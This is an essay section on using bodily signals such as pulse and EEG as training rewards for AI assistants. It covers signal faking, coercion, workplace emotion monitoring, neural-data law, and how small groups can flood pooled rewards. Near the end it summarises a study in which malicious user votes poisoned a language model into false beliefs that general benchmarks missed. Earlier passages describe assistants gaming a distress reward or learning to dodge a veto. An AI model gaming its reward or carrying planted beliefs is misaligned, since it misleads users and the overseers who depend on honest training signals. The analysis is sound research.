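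Limiting the optimisation would help because welfare in the table peaked at moderate pressure. But the peak shows up only in the welfare column, so a company couldn't find it by watching the signal alone. It could estimate the peak by having independent advisers review a few hundred conversations at each stage of training, and stop training when their judgements and the signal began to diverge. The advisers wouldn't need to measure welfare perfectly, but they would have to recognise bad advice.

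Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower limit, which is to subtract just enough reward for agreement with false beliefs that training doesn't make it more common. In the business-plan example with λ at 2, subtracting about 1.45 from the score for flattery keeps it at 1% of replies instead of 16%. Average welfare rises from 1.64 to 1.93, because training can still replace vague remarks with sound advice. The method needs reliable detection of the unwanted behaviour, so it would miss any flattery the detector didn't recognise. It also leaves the original 1% in place.

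The most cautious option is to use the bodily signal only as a veto. The assistant would learn from other rewards, and a sign of severe distress would stop a conversation or block the release of a new version until someone had investigated. The assistant would then gain nothing by making a calm user calmer. But a veto during ordinary conversations would produce many false alarms, because severe distress is rare. It would also interrupt useful bad news, including the truth about the business plan.

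If blocked conversations also lower the assistant's reward, it will learn to avoid the veto, which it can do by concealing distress, among other ways. Williams and colleagues' filter was a veto of this kind. A veto is safer when people apply it to a finished model and don't feed the result back into training. After its failed update, OpenAI adopted a similar policy, committing to block releases based on testers' concerns even if user tests looked good. A company that kept building new versions until one passed would still be selecting for whatever got past the testers, so it would need to limit the number of attempts or change the tests.

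## How people fake their signals or are forced to supply them

Bodily signals are probably harder to fake than words, at least usually, and even a poor signal can leave people with nothing to gain by lying. People who want to train AI on these signals sometimes make the stronger claim that the body cannot lie. They reason that a user may give a poor answer a thumbs-up to be polite, but being polite doesn't change her pulse. Taken literally, the stronger claim is false, since anyone can hold their breath or force a smile.

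### An experiment that made honesty pay

The best evidence for the weaker claim comes from an experiment on public goods. Suppose ten neighbours are considering hiring a security guard, who will protect all of them whether or not they contribute. If each pays in proportion to how much she says she values the guard, each has a reason to understate that value, and they may not hire a guard they all wanted. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and they have proved that no set of rules based only on people's reports can always choose the best outcome for the group, make honesty everyone's best strategy, cover the cost exactly and ensure that everyone expects to gain by taking part.

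Krajbich and three colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used brain scans to check people's reports of what a public good was worth to them, in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (2009). Ten people played 50 rounds each while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In each round, a screen showed the participant what an imaginary public good was worth to her, either a low value ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). She then learned the size of her group and the cost, $5 per member, and reported her value as high or low. The group got the good only if the reported values added up to more than the cost. Afterwards, a decoder guessed from her brain activity whether she had seen a high or low value, and she paid more tax if the guess and her report disagreed.

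A simplified version of the rule shows why a weak decoder can be enough. Let F be the fine for a disagreement and q the probability that the decoder is right. An honest person pays the fine when the decoder is wrong, and a liar pays it when the decoder is right, so on average

$$\text{extra cost of lying} = Fq - F(1-q) = F(2q-1)$$

With a $10 fine and a decoder that is right 60% of the time, honest people lose $4 a round on average and liars lose $6, so lying is worthwhile only if it saves more than $2 in tax. A bigger fine can make up for a worse decoder, but honest people pay it too. With a $100 fine, they would lose an average of $40 a round. The experiment's rules shared any surplus among the players, which partly offset these losses, but Krajbich acknowledges that people who dislike risk are harder to attract.

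Participants told the truth in 99.5% of rounds when they had a high value and 96.5% when they had a low one. The groups achieved 93% of the benefit that an all-knowing planner could have, while the best rule without brain data would in theory have achieved 23%.

People were honest because they believed that the scanner could catch them, and the decoder's actual accuracy had little to do with it. The decoder was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of four points, so it may have been barely better than a coin toss. At an accuracy below 55%, a person with a high value would have earned more by lying. But the researchers had told the participants to expect an accuracy of about 60% and gave them no feedback during the game. Afterwards, the participants guessed that it had been 64%.

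Lie detectors seem to work in a similar way. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. The council also expected the effect to wear off as people learned that a technique was inaccurate. A company training an AI needs readings for years, which gives its users plenty of time to find out how accurate its decoder is.

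The decoder also only had to recognise the brain's response to a dollar amount on a screen, whereas in real decisions people have to work out for themselves what a cleaner river is worth. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay for environmental proposals and found that the answers did not correlate with activity in the brain's valuation areas. Either the answers or the brain measure could be at fault, but a tax rule that fined people whenever the two disagreed would fine them more or less at random. Antonio Rangel, one of Krajbich's co-authors, was more hopeful. In a Caltech announcement, he imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote on whether to fund it.

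Krajbich says that the method might fail if people could interfere with the technology. If a participant practised until the decoder caught only 30% of her lies, while it still wrongly contradicted 40% of honest reports, the $10 fine would make her lose an average of $3 a round by lying and $4 by telling the truth, so she would do better to lie. Krajbich also writes that simpler signals, such as pupil size or facial muscle activity, might replace the scanner. They would be much cheaper, but most people can already control their faces without practice.

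### Learning to control the reading

Polygraph research is the longest-running test of whether people can beat a bodily measurement. A polygraph records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and sweating, much the same signals that a wristband collects. The National Research Council concluded that people can consciously alter each of these by mental or physical means. Among people untrained in such methods, the tests detected lies about a specific event much better than chance, but far from perfectly. The council thought there was enough evidence to worry that people could learn effective countermeasures. It couldn't tell whether an examiner looking for countermeasures would notice them.

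In one of the main experiments, *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (1994), Charles Honts, David Raskin and John Kircher taught countermeasures to 80 people who had committed a mock crime, and about half of them beat the test. Countermeasures can also defeat brain scans. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Giorgio Ganis and colleagues detected every liar in a simple laboratory task, but only a third after teaching the participants a covert countermeasure.

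These results come from people who wanted to hide one fact for a few minutes. A wristband user would have to keep up the effort all day, which is harder, but she would have far more time to practise, and nobody would be sitting opposite her watching for signs of it.

Biofeedback gives people that practice by showing them their own readings while they try to change them. Therapists use it to treat anxiety and high blood pressure. In *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback* (2014), Paul Lehrer and Richard Gevirtz describe how breathing at about six breaths a minute produces large swings in heart rate. Many stress scores treat high heart rate variability as a sign of calm, so slow breathing can improve the score within minutes. A wristband that displays its stress score is a biofeedback device, and the company could prevent this use only by hiding the score, which many customers bought the wristband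 to see.

Slow breathing isn't always faking, though. If it really calms the user, her score accurately measures how she feels. The training procedure is still wrong to credit the assistant's last reply for a change she brought about herself.

A user could also take beta blockers to get a calmer score. Musicians already take them to steady their hands on stage, and the World Anti-Doping Agency bans them in archery and shooting. The user's readings would look the same as those of somebody who takes them for a heart condition, so the company can't penalise the user without also penalising heart patients unless it demands medical records.

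The easiest way to fake a signal is to have the sensor measure something other than the customer. In 2015 the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu made *Unfit Bits*, a satire of insurers who reward customers for exercise. In it, metronomes, power tools and pets produced step counts for fitness trackers while the owners sat still. Online shops also sell motorised cradles that rock a phone so that it counts steps. A pulse sensor needs a living wearer, but that wearer doesn't have to be the customer.

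A company can counter faking by checking the wearer's identity from their heartbeat, adding sensors or asking for a webcam image at random moments. These checks would stop the metronome but not the slow breathing. They also require the company to collect more data from everyone, including the honest majority, and the heartbeat check would probably wrongly flag people with irregular heartbeats.

### When a reading is worth something

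Few people would bother to fake a stress score that only they could see. The temptation comes when someone else attaches a benefit to it. In the simplest model,

$$\text{gain from faking} = B - C - pL$$

where B is the benefit, C is the cost of the effort, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose that a car insurer gives drivers $200 a year off for calm readings. A driver who values the trouble of faking at $100, and thinks that she has a 5% chance of losing $500, comes out $75 ahead.

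Wearers have much less to gain from shifting a pooled signal than from getting a discount. If the wristband company averages the scores of 10,000 users, someone who exaggerates her distress by half of the full scale moves the average by 0.00005 of that scale. Hardly anyone would bother unless a large group agreed to do it together. Faking by individuals is therefore most likely when the reading also brings the wearer a direct benefit, such as a discount or faster service. A company that wants genuine training data has good reason not to use it for pricing, staff appraisal or anything else its users care about.

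Whether people hide or exaggerate their distress depends on what the company rewards. A driver who wants a discount for staying calm hides her stress. The same driver has a reason to sound distressed when she calls a help line that transfers distressed callers to a human. No single correction can remove both errors, and a decoder trained on data from both settings would learn from feigned calm as well as feigned distress.

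Fakers can also push honest people into faking. Suppose the insurer gives the discount to the calmest 40 of every 100 drivers, and 30 drivers successfully fake calm readings. That leaves 10 discounts for the other 70 drivers, some of whom will conclude that they have to fake too. If the insurer also uses the readings to train a voice assistant for the car, the assistant will lose little reward when it distracts people, because the drivers most anxious about their scores will be hiding their alarm.

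### Coercion, pressure and uninformed consent

A benefit large enough to make people fake a signal may also be large enough to make them supply one against their will. Philosophers usually define coercion by comparing a proposal with a baseline. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) and Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book of the same name distinguish threats, which make someone worse off than the baseline if she refuses, from offers, which leave her no worse off if she refuses. Both works discuss whether the baseline is what would normally happen to her or what she has a right to.

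A workable definition of coercion for sensors is that A threatens to make B worse off than she has a right to be unless she complies, and B has no reasonable alternative. Under pressure, refusing has bad consequences for B, but she still has an acceptable way out. With uninformed consent, B agrees freely but doesn't know something that would have mattered to her, such as that her readings will train a commercial product. These problems can occur together, and giving people more information fixes only uninformed consent.

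Threatening to take away a prisoner's family visits unless he wears a wristband is clearly coercion if he has a right to those visits. It is harder to say what is wrong with offering him a shorter sentence, since he can refuse and be no worse off. US federal research rules still restrict such offers, which suggests that an offer can be unfair without being coercive. The rules forbid benefits so large that a prisoner could no longer weigh the risks properly, given how few choices he has in prison, and they require that parole boards ignore whether he took part.

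An employee who will lose her job if she refuses to supply her signals may be facing either coercion or pressure, depending on her circumstances. A programmer with three other job offers can leave, but a warehouse worker in a town with one large employer can't. If the warehouse worker has a right to work without someone reading her emotions, the same policy coerces her. This is a problem for employers, who can't check every worker's savings and prospects before deciding whether a policy is acceptable. It is also an argument for a general ban on such policies at work instead of a rule that depends on each worker's consent.

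Suppose a patient with chronic pain needs an implant that records her brain activity to time its stimulation. Her doctor isn't threatening her by saying that treatment requires recording, because the device can't work without it. But if the hospital refuses to treat her unless the recordings also go to an AI company, it is using her need for treatment to get something the treatment doesn't require. That is coercion if she has a right to the treatment and can't get it elsewhere. If the hospital instead shares the recordings but leaves the AI company out of the consent form, her consent is uninformed.

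Whether a car insurer is rewarding drivers for being monitored or penalizing them for refusing depends on the baseline price, which is hard to choose. An insurer that normally charges $1,000 and charges monitored drivers $900 is making an offer. If it instead raises the normal price to $1,100 and charges monitored drivers $1,000, the difference is still $100, but it looks more like a penalty for refusing. Both schemes are at most pressure as long as other insurers sell an unmonitored policy for $1,000. But a driver who needs her car to get to work has no reasonable way to refuse if the law requires insurance and every insurer demands a sensor.

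The last case is a user who loses a service if she refuses to supply her signals. Losing a music app is an annoyance, but losing the only practical way to apply for unemployment benefit would leave her without something she has a right to. The GDPR, the European data-protection law, is stricter than the definition here because it treats consent as doubtful whenever a company makes its service conditional on data the service doesn't need. By that standard, even the music app would have trouble justifying a compulsory wristband, though it could ask users to wear one voluntarily.

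### Having to wear a sensor and having to look happy

An employer that forces workers to wear sensors takes away some of their privacy, and if it also punishes bad readings, it forces them to appear content. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described an older form of this demand in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of emotional work that drew on flight attendants. She distinguished surface acting, in which a worker displays a feeling she doesn't have, from deep acting, in which she tries to produce the feeling itself. Surface acting is enough to pass a camera check for smiles, but a sensor that measures pulse and sweat would make the demand harder to meet, because a worker who smiles through an insult may still get a bad score.

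Forcing people to appear content wrongs them in a way that monitoring alone doesn't, because they can no longer object by showing that they're unhappy. The effort of acting may also harm them. In a 2011 meta-analysis, *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor*, Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe found that people who did more faking or hiding of emotions at work (surface acting) tended to have worse well-being. Most of that evidence is correlational, so part of the link may be that unhappy people have more to hide.

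A requirement to look content also ruins the data. Suppose that 30 of a firm's 100 workers are distressed and that a perfect sensor would detect all of them. The firm begins to penalise bad scores, and 25 of the 30 learn to conceal their distress, so the sensor detects 5. Then an AI that plans the shifts moves people to night work. Sixty workers are now distressed, but 54 of them conceal it:

| | Distressed | Concealing it | Detected |
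|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing required, old shifts | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Calm required, old shifts | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Calm required, night shifts | 60 | 54 | 6 |

The number of distressed people has doubled, but the number detected has risen by only one. If the AI's reward depends on the number detected, the reward barely falls when the AI makes 30 more people miserable. A more accurate sensor wouldn't solve this, because it would give the workers a stronger reason to learn to hide their distress better, take a drug or avoid the difficult customers who upset them.

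An employer can pressure workers to display certain emotions without announcing a rule. If workers know that their manager sees the scores, some will try to look calm just in case. Requiring people to wear sensors therefore tends to force them to control what they show, unless the employer can convince them that nobody with power over them will ever see their readings.

### Monitoring at work and in school

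The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that a Canon subsidiary in Beijing had introduced a smile-recognition system that let only smiling employees enter the office or book a meeting room. The company intended it to make the office more cheerful, but the system could not distinguish employees who were happy from those who smiled only to get access.

Call centres have used subtler systems. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2019 that the insurer MetLife used software from a company called Cogito to listen to its agents' voices. The screen showed a coffee cup if an agent sounded tired and a heart if the agent didn't sound empathetic enough. Supervisors could review how many prompts each agent received. MetLife said that customer satisfaction had risen by 13%, which may be true, but customer satisfaction is a poor measure of how the agents felt.

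Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls between customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Hungarian data-protection authority found in 2022 that this breached several of the GDPR's main principles. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority said the bank should have weighed the employees' interests separately from the customers', because employees are in a subordinate position.

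Reports of brain monitoring at work are less reliable. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2018 that a factory in Hangzhou fitted production workers' caps with sensors that read their brain activity, and that managers used the readings to change the pace of work. It also reported an electricity company's claim, made without published evidence, that such devices had increased its profits by about two billion yuan. The monitoring could have been real even if the readings were useless, and a worker moved to another task because of a false reading is still harmed.

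The best-documented school case is also from China. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* filmed pupils at a primary school in Jinhua wearing headbands made by BrainCo, an American start-up. Lights on the front showed the teacher which pupils were concentrating, and parents could see the scores. One boy said his parents punished him for low scores. A neuroscientist told the newspaper that a child who fidgeted or had an itch could change the signal. That November, *The Guardian* reported that the local education authorities had suspended the headbands after public criticism.

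A ten-year-old in that classroom had little choice about wearing the headband and a strong reason to look attentive. *EdSurge*, an education news site, reported in 2017 that BrainCo hoped to collect students' brainwaves in a very large database and use it to improve its software. That would train a decoder, which is different from using attention scores as the reward for an AI teacher. None of these news reports describes an employer or school that did the latter.

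Government workers in the United States have long faced compulsory bodily tests. The Department of Energy was using the polygraph to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories when the National Research Council studied the method. The council concluded that a test strict enough to catch most spies would implicate hundreds, perhaps thousands, of innocent employees for each spy it caught. It also warned that the screening could damage morale and drive away people with scarce skills.

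### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban is limited to these places mainly because the imbalance of power there makes workers and students especially vulnerable.

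The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, interpret the ban broadly. They aren't binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. Work includes job interviews and probation, and biometric data include heartbeats, EEG, gaze and typing patterns as well as faces. Systems that infer emotion only from the words of a text fall outside the ban. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

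| Allowed under the ban | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks customers' anger by voice | It tracks its employees' anger |
| Someone learns a language at home with an app that reads emotions | A school requires students to use the app |
| A system detects a pilot's fatigue | A system detects boredom in office staff |
| A device detects anxiety in workers who handle dangerous chemicals | An employer monitors general stress or looks for burnout |

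The last prohibition would surprise many wellness companies because it applies even when an employer wants to find burnout in order to prevent it. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and forbids employers from using data collected under the exception for any other purpose. It also says that continuous monitoring with wearables may itself increase stress at work.

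Some of the ban's boundaries are unclear. It doesn't cover systems that detect pain or fatigue, which count as physical states, but a grimace of pain can look like anger. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act doesn't explain how moods differ from emotions. It is also unclear whether the ban covers products that detect emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program for transcribing meetings.

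The ban covers inferring people's emotions and doesn't mention using their signals as a training reward. If an employer runs a stress decoder on its staff and trains an assistant on the output, it breaks the law by running the decoder, whatever it does with the scores. A developer might try to avoid the ban by using raw pulse as the reward, so that no part of the system labels anyone as stressed. Regulators could reply that a system designed to calm people by responding to their pulse still infers their emotions, even if it never labels them. No court appears to have decided the question.

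Training in a laboratory is mostly outside the Act, which exempts research and development before a system goes on the market. The Commission says this exemption even lets developers experiment with manipulative techniques. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that gave prototype wristbands to an office for a month would have to comply.

The wristband company's ordinary customers use the assistant at home, not at work or school. The Act allows emotion recognition there but classes it as high-risk, unless it amounts to harmful manipulation, which the Act bans everywhere. A July 2026 amendment, summarised in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, which will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems like this one. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the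 Act's transparency duties, including the duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions, have applied since 2 August 2026.

The GDPR fills part of the gap because it covers any use of personal data, including training. A company therefore needs a legal basis for turning its customers' pulse readings into a reward signal, and it generally can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the readings reveal something about a person's health, the company usually needs that person's explicit consent.

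### Neural data in Chile and the United States

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court decided a case former senator Guido Girardi had brought against Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets. Girardi had bought a headset and used the free version of Emotiv's software, which stored his recordings on the company's servers and didn't let him export them. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that research use required his specific consent and ordered the company to delete his data. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

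The judgment is about one man's recordings and doesn't mention reward. But its reasoning applies to more than collecting data, because the court objected to a second use of data that Girardi had knowingly produced. Training a commercial AI would also be a second use, so a Chilean court could apply the same argument to it.

In the United States, four states had passed laws on neural data by the end of 2025. Each one added such data to an existing privacy law, and the definitions differ in ways that matter for a wristband:

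| State and year | What it protects | How it bears on training |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Data from the brain or other nerves, if a company uses them to identify people | Requires consent for any use, but training seldom involves identification |
| California, 2024 | Data from the brain or other nerves, unless inferred from non-neural data | People can limit use to what the service needs |
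| Montana, 2025 | Data from the brain or other nerves | Requires separate consent for uses beyond the main purpose |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Data from the brain and spinal cord only | Requires consent, and companies must disclose whether they train large language models on personal data |

EEG falls under most of these definitions. A pulse reading probably doesn't, because the sensor measures blood flow and not the nerves that control it. Other parts of the same privacy laws may still protect it as health data. An AI company could therefore face stricter rules for a noisy EEG signal than for a heart rate that better indicates how the user feels. These are also consumer laws, and except for California's, they largely exclude employees, the people most likely to have no choice about supplying their signals.

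Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill covers not just brain recordings but also heart rate variability, eye movements, voice and facial expression, where these can reveal a person's mental state. But it would only direct the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject and recommend rules, so passing it would not by itself restrict data collection or training.

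In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which also covers other bodily data that can reveal mental states. It advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity, and asks for explicit consent. These principles appear to apply to training as well as to collection and inference. They aren't legally binding, so workers could sue an employer for ignoring them only if their country had put them into law.

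## How a small or organised group can dominate a pooled signal

One user who exaggerates her distress hardly moves an average over 10,000 people, but a group can move it a good deal. Flooding means that a group supplies so many signals, or such strong ones, that it has more influence over the pooled signal than its numbers warrant. If the company takes a plain average, the effect is

$$\text{shift in the average} = \frac{m \times d}{n}$$

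where n is the total number of readings and m is the number that come from the group. The letter d stands for how far the group's readings are from what they would be if its members felt and acted like everyone else. A group can flood the pool by raising m, d or both.

False accounts raise m. Computer scientists call the use of such accounts a Sybil attack. The company's server receives only numbers, and it may not be able to tell whether a living body produced them. John Douceur, who analysed the attack in 2002, concluded that a large network can't reliably prevent it unless a trusted authority checks who people are.

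Real people, each with one account, can also coordinate by agreeing on what to react to and when. If 500 of 10,000 users exaggerate their distress by half the scale, the average moves by 0.025. That would reverse the company's choice between two versions of its assistant whose averages differ by 0.02. If the company averages over readings rather than people, a small group can also dominate by being more active. For example, 50 users who bring up a subject 40 times a month supply 2,000 readings on it, while 400 users who mention it once supply 400.

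Finally, people with very strong reactions can flood the signal without false accounts or any agreement, and they may not know that the company pools their readings. Flooding in this sense describes a group's influence and implies no blame. How the flooding happens matters because an identity check would stop the false accounts but not the 500 real customers, and a search for coordination would not flag people who are sincerely upset.

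The word "extremist" is confusing here because it can refer to a group's aims or to the size of its readings. Someone planning a political murder may be calm, while someone with panic disorder may have the highest readings in the pool and no interest in politics. Anger and organised action don't always go together either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, 21 of them devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. In those 21 communities, 30% of posts were toxic. But people who posted about taking action against AI, for example by disguising images to spoil them as training data, were less likely to post toxic content than others in the same community. A company that removed its angriest users from the pool could easily miss the organisers.

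### Thirty people against 970

Suppose the wristband company pools readings from 1,000 users. Its assistant starts to answer questions about weddings between people of different religions in the same way as questions about any other wedding. The change slightly pleases 970 users, who react at +1. The other 30 belong to a group that considers such marriages an abomination, and they react at −40:

$$970 \times 1 + 30 \times (-40) = 970 - 1200 = -230$$

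The total is negative, so training moves the assistant back to its old behaviour, and 3% of the users have outweighed the other 97%. Any reaction stronger than 970/30, or about 32, would have been enough. In general, a share p of the users outweighs a mildly pleased majority if it reacts more than (1 − p)/p times as strongly. A tenth of the users would need to react more than 9 times as strongly, and a hundredth more than 99 times.

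Now suppose the company makes the screen flash when a message arrives. Again, 970 users find the change slightly useful and react at +1. The other 30 get migraines from the flashing light, and their severe pain registers as −40 each. The total is again −230, so the company drops the flashing screen, but this time most people would say it made the right decision.

The readings alone can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same list of 1,000 numbers. Any pooling rule that uses only those numbers must give the same result for both. This applies to sums, and also to medians and other rules that limit extreme values.

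| How the company decides | Wedding answers | Flashing screen |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the readings | Drops them | Drops it |
| It counts the people who react positively | Keeps them | Keeps it |
| It trains on clicks in the usual way | Keeps them | Keeps it |

The last row follows from a weakness of ordinary RLHF. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that ordinary RLHF discounts people with strong preferences. In the paper's example, 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, and RLHF favours the first option however strongly the 30% feel.

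The same thing happens with the 970 people and the 30 under the usual preference formula. A person whose reaction is +1 clicks in favour of the change about 73% of the time, and a person at −40 almost never does. About 71% of all clicks therefore favour the change, and the reward model gives it a score of roughly +0.9, although the average reaction is −0.23. The score would be the same if the 30 were at −4,000, because a click doesn't record how strongly a person objects.

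Aouad and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the reward model. In simulations with AI personas based on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Their proof assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, which isn't true when 970 people react mildly and 30 react very strongly. In that case, the new method would also favour the preference of the 970. Training on clicks takes almost no account of how strongly people feel. If a company switched to summing bodily signals, a few very strong reactions could outweigh all the others.

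### Utility monsters

Nozick described the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total welfare. If an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and the monster 100, the total is highest when the monster gets all the apples. The same reasoning would require people to make much greater sacrifices, as long as the monster gained more than they lost.

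The 30 objectors to mixed weddings are together a small utility monster, since each of them outweighs 40 other users. Parfit replied to Nozick that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours. That reply is less reassuring for a pooled signal, where a reaction 33 times as strong as other people's was enough to dominate. A person whose skin conductance rises steeply whenever she is slightly annoyed could have the same influence without feeling anything unusual, unless the company rescaled her readings.

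However, strong feeling alone doesn't explain what is wrong with the objectors' victory. People recoil from Nozick's monster because everyone else has to give up so much for its pleasure. Few would object to 970 people giving up a flashing screen to spare 30 others a migraine, though the numbers are the same as for the weddings. The difference seems to be that the migraine patients are suffering from something the company did to them, while the objectors are upset about how other people live.

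### Feelings about other people's lives

The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism but thought it should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued this in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*. In his view, people's duties to each other come from a general goodwill towards everyone. Goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help him hurt another, so his pleasure in her suffering shouldn't count in favour of causing it.

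The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to go further and exclude external preferences, which concern what other people get, while counting personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person gets for herself. In an example from the *Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* (reproduced online by BLTC Research), a man's wish to be rich and his neighbour's wish to be rich should both count, but the man's wish that his neighbour be poor should not.

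In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that counting external preferences counts some people twice. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 100 residents want to swim, 120 want to see plays, and 40 never swim but support the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins 140 to 120, even though more people would use the theatre. Each swimmer is counted once through her own preference and partly again through her admirers' preferences.

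Excluding external preferences gives the expected result in both of the company's cases. The objectors' distress about other people's weddings no longer counts, so the total becomes +970 and the assistant keeps its new answers. The migraines still count, so the company removes the flashing screen. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion clearly applies to objectors who hate the couples, but less clearly to those who sincerely fear for the couples' souls, because they wish the couples well.

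The two proposals also differ over feelings that come from kindness. Dworkin's rule excludes a mother's distress at her son's migraine, while the argument from malice gives no reason to exclude it. Excluding such distress prevents a patient with five worried relatives from having more influence than a patient who lives alone, though it may seem harsh. Harsanyi later moved closer to Dworkin on this point.

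Either way, someone has to judge which feelings count. A reading of −40 doesn't show why a user was upset, so the company would have to ask. This would bring back the self-reports that bodily signals were meant to replace, and give the objectors a reason to claim that the wedding answers caused them headaches. The judges could also be biased. People in power have often dismissed justified complaints as envy, and a rule against counting envy might exclude the anger of underpaid workers at their employer's wealth.

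According to the dictionary entry, critics doubt there is a clear line between personal and external preferences. Some feelings are both, and Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) has a separate heading for personal preferences based on external ones. For instance, a man may become anxious whenever a foreigner sits next to him on the bus. His anxiety is about his own journey, but it comes from a prejudice about who should be sitting there.

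The company could ask whether a person would still have reacted if she hadn't known what others were doing. This test would keep the migraine patients' reactions and exclude the objectors'. But it would also exclude a woman who becomes angry when she learns that her employer pays men more for the same work. She has a legitimate complaint about her own pay, even though she reacts only because of what she has learned about other people.

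A defender of exclusion can reply that the company can't avoid making a judgement. If it adds up all the readings, it has decided that hatred counts as much as pain. Dworkin argued for rights that take certain decisions out of the majority's hands, especially those that external preferences are likely to determine. He didn't expect governments to sort preferences one by one. The company could similarly decide in advance that its assistant will answer questions about lawful marriages, whatever the readings are. This would still be a moral decision, but the company could publish the rule for others to criticise, and it wouldn't have to investigate any user's motives.

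### Why rewarding strong reactions encourages outrage

People who know that stronger reactions have more influence gain by exaggerating. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for people who compare an AI's outputs and want to influence what it learns. They prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. In their example, one person disagrees with everybody else and gets his way by overstating his preference about a feature that none of them cares about.

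Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that preventing people from exaggerating can reduce total welfare. If a method makes honesty the best strategy for each of k people, then without further assumptions it may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare, or a tenth with ten people. The proof uses a theorem that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options. These are worst cases, and the researchers show that a better compromise between honesty and welfare is possible under extra assumptions. They establish that people can have a strong incentive to exaggerate, but not how often real raters do so.

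A person can overstate a preference by clicking dishonestly, but to produce a stronger bodily signal she has to trick the sensor or actually become more upset. A group that wants influence therefore has a reason to make its members angrier. Suppose the 30 objectors would normally react to the wedding answers at −30 each. The total would be 970 − 900 = 70, and the assistant would keep its new answers. If the group's leader shows the objectors alarming videos every evening until they react at −35 each, the total falls to −80 and the assistant drops those answers.

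If the 970 reacted at +1.3 instead of +1, their total would be 1,261, enough to outweigh the objectors even if each objector reacted at −40. But it is hard to organise a large number of people who each care only a little. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about lobbying in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups with little at stake.

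Adding up readings also penalises people who cope well, because their weaker reactions count for less. If the migraine patients learn a technique that weakens their reaction to the flashing screen from −40 to −30, the total becomes positive and the company brings the screen back.

Some evidence suggests that social rewards increase expressed outrage. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and retweets for outraged posts tended to express more outrage later. The study measured what people wrote, not their bodily responses, so some may have been expressing outrage they didn't feel. Outrage would be harder to fake in a system that rewarded bodily arousal, so such a system might encourage people to actually feel it, but this is a prediction.

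### What is known from attacks on other training data

The nearest experiment to flooding used votes on a chatbot's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a malicious user with an ordinary account, who could ask questions and vote on the answers but not write them. One test aimed to make a language model describe an invented animal called a wag as real. The malicious votes made up 200 of 2,000 training examples. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only such scores would have missed the false belief.

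False financial news produced a more worrying result. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all favour the same outcome, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract them. If this is right, a flood would work best on subjects that few other people care about. The 30 wedding objectors are outnumbered by 970 people who react to the same answers, but a group trying to change what an assistant says about a small religious sect might be the only people reacting to those answers.

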